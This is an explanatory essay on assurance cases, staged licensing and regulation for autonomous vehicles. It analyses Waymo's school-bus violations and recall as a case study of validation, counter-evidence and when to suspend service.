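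The case begins with a claim about the whole system. An argument divides this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, proof or record to support. Every step relies on assumptions, for example that the buses on a test track look like real ones, and the authors should write these down too. A good case also lists counter-evidence, meaning failures, near misses and test results that weigh against a claim, and explains why the claim still holds. A folder of test reports may contain much of the same material, but it doesn't show which conclusions have no support.

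### A case for stopping at school buses

The claim "the vehicle does not pass a loading school bus" needs a maximum failure rate and a definition of wrongful passing before anyone can argue for it. The rate could be, for example, fewer than one wrongful pass in 10,000 encounters. Engineers could borrow the definition from NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter with questions for Waymo. That definition covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is loading or unloading, or is finishing, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out.

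In the incident that prompted the letter, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm. A claim defined only for cars behind or facing the bus would not have covered this.

The case might then rest on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
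| The car recognises a stopped school bus and its signals | Recorded encounters, including glare, rain and side streets | Flashing lights and unusual viewpoints |
| While the car believes the signals are on, it stays put | Model checking of the decision program, plus simulation | Another feature may override the rule |
| A remote assistant's mistake almost never releases the car | Recorded scenes with known answers, mixed into normal work | Little published data on assistants' errors |
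| The evidence applies to the software now on the road | Retests after each update | A change elsewhere can alter this decision |
| The company finds out about wrongful passes | Cameras on buses, vehicle logs | Some districts have no cameras |

The first three claims limit the error rate, and the other two keep that limit valid over time. If the first three cover every way of passing a bus, the rate of wrongful passes can't exceed the sum of those three claims' failure rates.

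The claim about the assistant is the weakest. Suppose, as before, that cars ask an assistant about one encounter in twenty, and that assistants wrongly release the car in 1% of their answers. That alone produces one wrongful pass in 2,000 encounters, five times the limit. If engineers allow half of the permitted errors to come from assistants, no more than one answer in 1,000 may wrongly release the car. Showing this takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, by the zero-failure calculation. It may be easier to change the design so that one wrong answer can't release the car.

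In a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked what part remote assistance played at school buses and what criteria a person or a car used to decide to proceed. Forty days later, a car drove past a bus in Austin because a remote assistant had wrongly answered "No".

Another weakness is the assumption that the list covers every way of failing. No test can establish that, so counter-evidence is valuable. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, nobody issued a citation, and the company found the event through its own monitoring. In an assurance case, the event would count against the second claim until engineers explained it and either fixed the software or weakened the claim.

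### What the standards require

Several standards and guides set out what such a case should cover. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many hazards and situations for developers to consider, but sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. ISO 21448 covers dangers caused by an inadequate specification or by limits in the system's abilities, rather than by something breaking. The truck whose thirty-centimetre rule requires it to cross shallow but fast water has this kind of problem.

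ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. The University of York has produced guidance, called SACE, for assuring any kind of autonomous system in complex environments, and companion guidance for components that use machine learning.

| Framework | On decisions | On human roles |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The developer must argue that the vehicle handles its operating domain and must define measurements that could show a claim to be false | Covers passengers, other road users and people whose work affects safety, such as mechanics |
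| ISO 21448 | Developers look for conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, and try to shrink the set of dangerous situations nobody has identified | Includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Connects safety measures in the design to tests of the complete vehicle | Includes how users and the vehicle share or hand over the driving |
| York's SACE | Developers analyse the system's decisions for hazardous outcomes, and plan for operation outside the intended context | Treats people as part of that context, including in any handover |

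None of these frameworks can determine the right decision at a particular bus or bridge. A company could follow UL 4600 carefully and still set a limit on wrongful passes that a school district would reject. The frameworks make that choice visible, which helps outsiders challenge it if the company lets them read the assurance case.

### Licences that widen with the evidence

Tate, Grier and colleagues at IDA (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, proposed widening a machine's permissions as evidence grows, much as a learner can start driving before proving that she can drive everywhere. They want licensing bodies to examine how a system makes decisions as well as which decisions it makes.

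They consider formal methods important because different licensing bodies can examine a proof independently. A proof's preconditions also translate naturally into limits on a licence. For example, if the proof that the truck stops before deep water depends on its cameras seeing the surface, the licence can restrict the truck to daylight until engineers have evidence that the cameras can see the surface at night.

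For the truck, with invented stages, the scheme might look like this:

| Stage | What the truck may decide alone | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose among surveyed roads; stop and ask at any water | 300 flooded crossings with no bad recommendation |
| 2 | Wait or take a surveyed detour without asking | 3,000 flooded crossings with no bad recommendation |
| 3 | Cross water that meets agreed limits on depth and current | Continued monitoring |

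The zero-failure calculation gives an upper limit of one bad recommendation in 100 after the first stage and one in 1,000 after the second. A fleet that met 100 flooded crossings a month would need three months for the first stage and two and a half years for the second.

A narrow licence also makes it hard to collect evidence for a wider one. At stage 1 the truck never decides for itself to cross water, so engineers would have to record what it would have done and compare that with the dispatcher's decision. They get some evidence when she sends it across and it arrives safely, but when she refuses a crossing the truck would have made, they don't find out whether it would have been safe. The evidence will therefore be thinnest for crossings where the truck's decision differs from the dispatcher's, and those matter most for the next licence.

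Tate and colleagues expected that software that keeps learning would not retain the abilities and limits it had when an authority first certified it, so certification would have to be continuous. They also thought that formal checks during operation might slow down split-second decisions too much, and that most assurance should therefore come before deployment. Pek and Althoff have since shown with their path checker that some collision checks can run fast enough on board.

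Permissions should be able to shrink as well. In April 2026, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviewed six events in Phoenix in which cars had driven past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers found and dealt with the root causes, as Waymo told NHTSA in June. The second condition is more demanding, because a mitigation may work for ramp signs in Phoenix without fixing what causes cars to drive between cones in California.

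### What the law demands

Few legal systems license machines in stages like these, but many require some evidence about the machines' decisions. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Approval authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documents and have the car tested on a track and in traffic. The system must monitor whether the driver is available and give her time to respond when it asks her to take over. If she doesn't respond, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

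In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on the draft of a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests, and monitoring after release.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle can be authorised only if it travels to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car that regularly passed stopped school buses could therefore fail without hitting anyone. The general benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than average driving. A person in the vehicle may have to respond to a takeover request but is otherwise not responsible for how it drives itself. When nobody in the vehicle has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Much of the scheme depends on detailed regulations,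 and the government has been aiming to complete it in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no comparable federal approval of driving decisions. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests adding tests of how automated vehicles behave at school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He accepts that passing a road test wouldn't prove a vehicle safe, but says the test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give regulators firmer grounds for a recall.

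NHTSA's main powers apply after release, when it can investigate and require recalls. It can also compel answers. A company that failed to respond properly to NHTSA's December letter risked fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. The NTSB can only make recommendations. Koopman lists six recommendations made since 2015 for which the NTSB rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable.

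US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, sets the department's rules for autonomy in weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing, further evaluation after changes, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The medical truck would fall outside the directive because it carries no weapon, even though its decisions could lead to deaths.

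### The school-bus recall as a test of validation

Under the American system, much of the evidence about a decision appears after release. Waymo's school-bus recall is unusually informative because bus cameras recorded violations before and after the repair.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School year begins in Austin |
| Mid-September | Waymo widely deploys the software release that introduced the fault |
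| 22 September | First known event that Waymo ties to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across its fleet |
| 20 November | Austin's school district, with 19 violations on record, demands that Waymo suspend service in school-bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
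| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24 |
| 25 March | Another violation in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query, RQ26006 |

The recall report describes a fault in which cars set off again because their software determined that they were blocking a bus. It links 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* describes video of 19 violations in Austin alone by 14 November. So at least seven had another cause, or a cause that Waymo hadn't established when it filed the report.

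Atlanta's records support the same conclusion. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations there since May 2025, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times gives six. If any happened in May, they came before the August release that introduced the fault.

The school district thought the repair had already failed by 20 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo's lawyers, says that five violations came after the company wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five violations are weak evidence against the repair itself, because Waymo was still installing it and some of the cars may have had the old software, but they do show that Waymo's assurance about the updates was premature.

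The violations after 17 November are harder to excuse. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations by mid-January, five more than in November. Allowing for holidays, those five occurred in roughly five weeks of term. If the earlier rate of about 1.5 a week had continued, the expected number would have been seven or eight, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The early figures therefore don't show whether the repair reduced violations, but they do show that it did not end them. One of the five was the pass that followed the assistant's wrong answer, and a repair to the car's priorities could not have prevented it.

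Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Peña was talking about the updated software and Koopman about the whole record, so the two claims don't quite conflict. Judging either claim requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

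In its recall query, NHTSA states that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the remedy was complete. Austin's public count up to January lists 19 incidents before that point and five after, so the agency must have found many more later ones, perhaps in other cities or in Waymo's own records. This is strong evidence that the remedy didn't fully fix the problem. It doesn't prove that the cars got worse, because the later incidents span nearly a year between the remedy and the query, while only about two months passed between the faulty release's wide deployment and the completed remedy. The query gives no counts. In December, NHTSA had asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure that would make it possible to calculate an incident rate.

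Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is useful evidence. If Austin had about 20 weeks of term between then and early November, cars still met as many buses and the cameras still worked, going that long without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate.

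But a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known event. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. A lack of citations in a city without cameras is therefore much weaker evidence that no violations occurred. Even if Waymo's cars now behave well at school buses, the query can still lead to a finding that the November 2025 remedy was inadequate, since later changes may have solved the problem.

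### When should an operator stand down?

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked whether Waymo had suspended service during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

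Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when its software is proven to keep breaking a traffic law, and whether outsiders should take part in the decision. He notes that a person with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost her licence, and suggests a version of the points system for human drivers. Repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating or to exclude the situation where they occur from its operating domain.

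Comparing a fleet with one driver is too harsh on the fleet, which drives as far as thousands of people do, so points would have to depend on violations per mile or per bus. But a citation usually changes a human driver's behaviour. Koopman gives a repeat rate of only 2% for drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras. A fleet will keep making the same mistake in every car until engineers fix the software.

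Suspending service may also cause injuries, because people will travel in other cars instead. A reader of Koopman's article raised this objection, asking whether worse behaviour in a few rare situations is acceptable if there are many fewer deaths and injuries overall. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. As a rough calculation, if Waymo's cars drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours in question (an invented figure), and human drivers replaced every mile, the suspension would lead to one extra injury crash about every six and a half weeks. It would prevent about ten wrongful passes in that time, so it would reduce injury crashes overall only if more than one in ten of those passes would have injured someone.

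The true proportion is surely much lower, which gives Waymo a reasonable argument against a complete suspension. However, the calculation counts a minor bump between two cars the same as running over a child, and it assumes that human drivers would replace even the miles the cars drive empty. It also leaves out less drastic options. Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars, or avoiding school buses by using the online apps that track them. A company could adopt either measure in a single city while it looked for the remaining causes.

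Waymo has restricted its service because of other dangers, such as freeway construction zones and floods. It may have judged those dangers to be greater, or the restrictions less costly. With a threshold agreed in advance, the district would have known what would lead to a restriction, and the company would have had less room to decide whether to restrict service after seeing the cost.

### Can an assurance case prove its authors wrong?

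The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long raised this objection. The classic example is the RAF's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that decades of successful flying meant the aircraft was safe.

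People can make the same assumption about a fleet with millions of good miles. Koopman observes that if the school-bus failures were new, the earlier miles came from different software and didn't predict them, and if they were old, Waymo had either missed them or failed to deal with them. The recall report supports the first explanation for 12 citations, but the second could still explain the remaining violations.

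Independent reviewers can help, especially if they have to argue the opposite claim. A reviewer asked to show how the car would pass a loading bus would look for features that make it move, approaches from side streets, and answers that let it proceed. She would need access to the software and test records, and enough independence that an unwelcome report wouldn't lose her the next contract. Even then, reviewers who share the developers' training may overlook the same things.

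UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim has become doubtful. If a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week and the claim allows one wrongful pass in 10,000, one violation should occur about every ten weeks. Two in the same week could serve as the threshold, since this would cause a false alarm only about once in four years. If the true rate were two a week, the alarm would go off in about 60% of weeks, so detecting the problem would seldom take more than a month.

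The indicator has to come from a source other than the judgement it checks. A car that wrongly classifies a bus's signals as off will not record a violation when it passes. Cameras on the bus can still catch the violation, and so can a person who later reviews a sample of the car's video. The indicator also needs a threshold that triggers an action. Waymo's engineers noticed in October 2025 that their cars were passing buses more often, and they found the fault, but the cars kept operating among school buses until the repair was ready. A threshold could have triggered a temporary restriction while the engineers worked.

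Retesting after each update guards against relying on outdated evidence. Waymo reports that it validated the November fix before installing it. That validation may have correctly shown that cars no longer set off to get out of a bus's way, but the district cared whether they passed buses for any reason. Engineers should therefore retest the top claim as well as the repaired fault, against every kind of failure they know about, including a wrong answer from an assistant.

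Comparing software versions can make this manageable. If engineers run the old and new versions on 30,000 recorded encounters and the decisions differ in only 40, they can examine those 40 one by one. They also need to simulate each one, because the recording shows only what happened after the old decision. Both versions may be wrong in encounters where they agree, so engineers can check a sample of these against bus-camera footage to estimate how often that happens.
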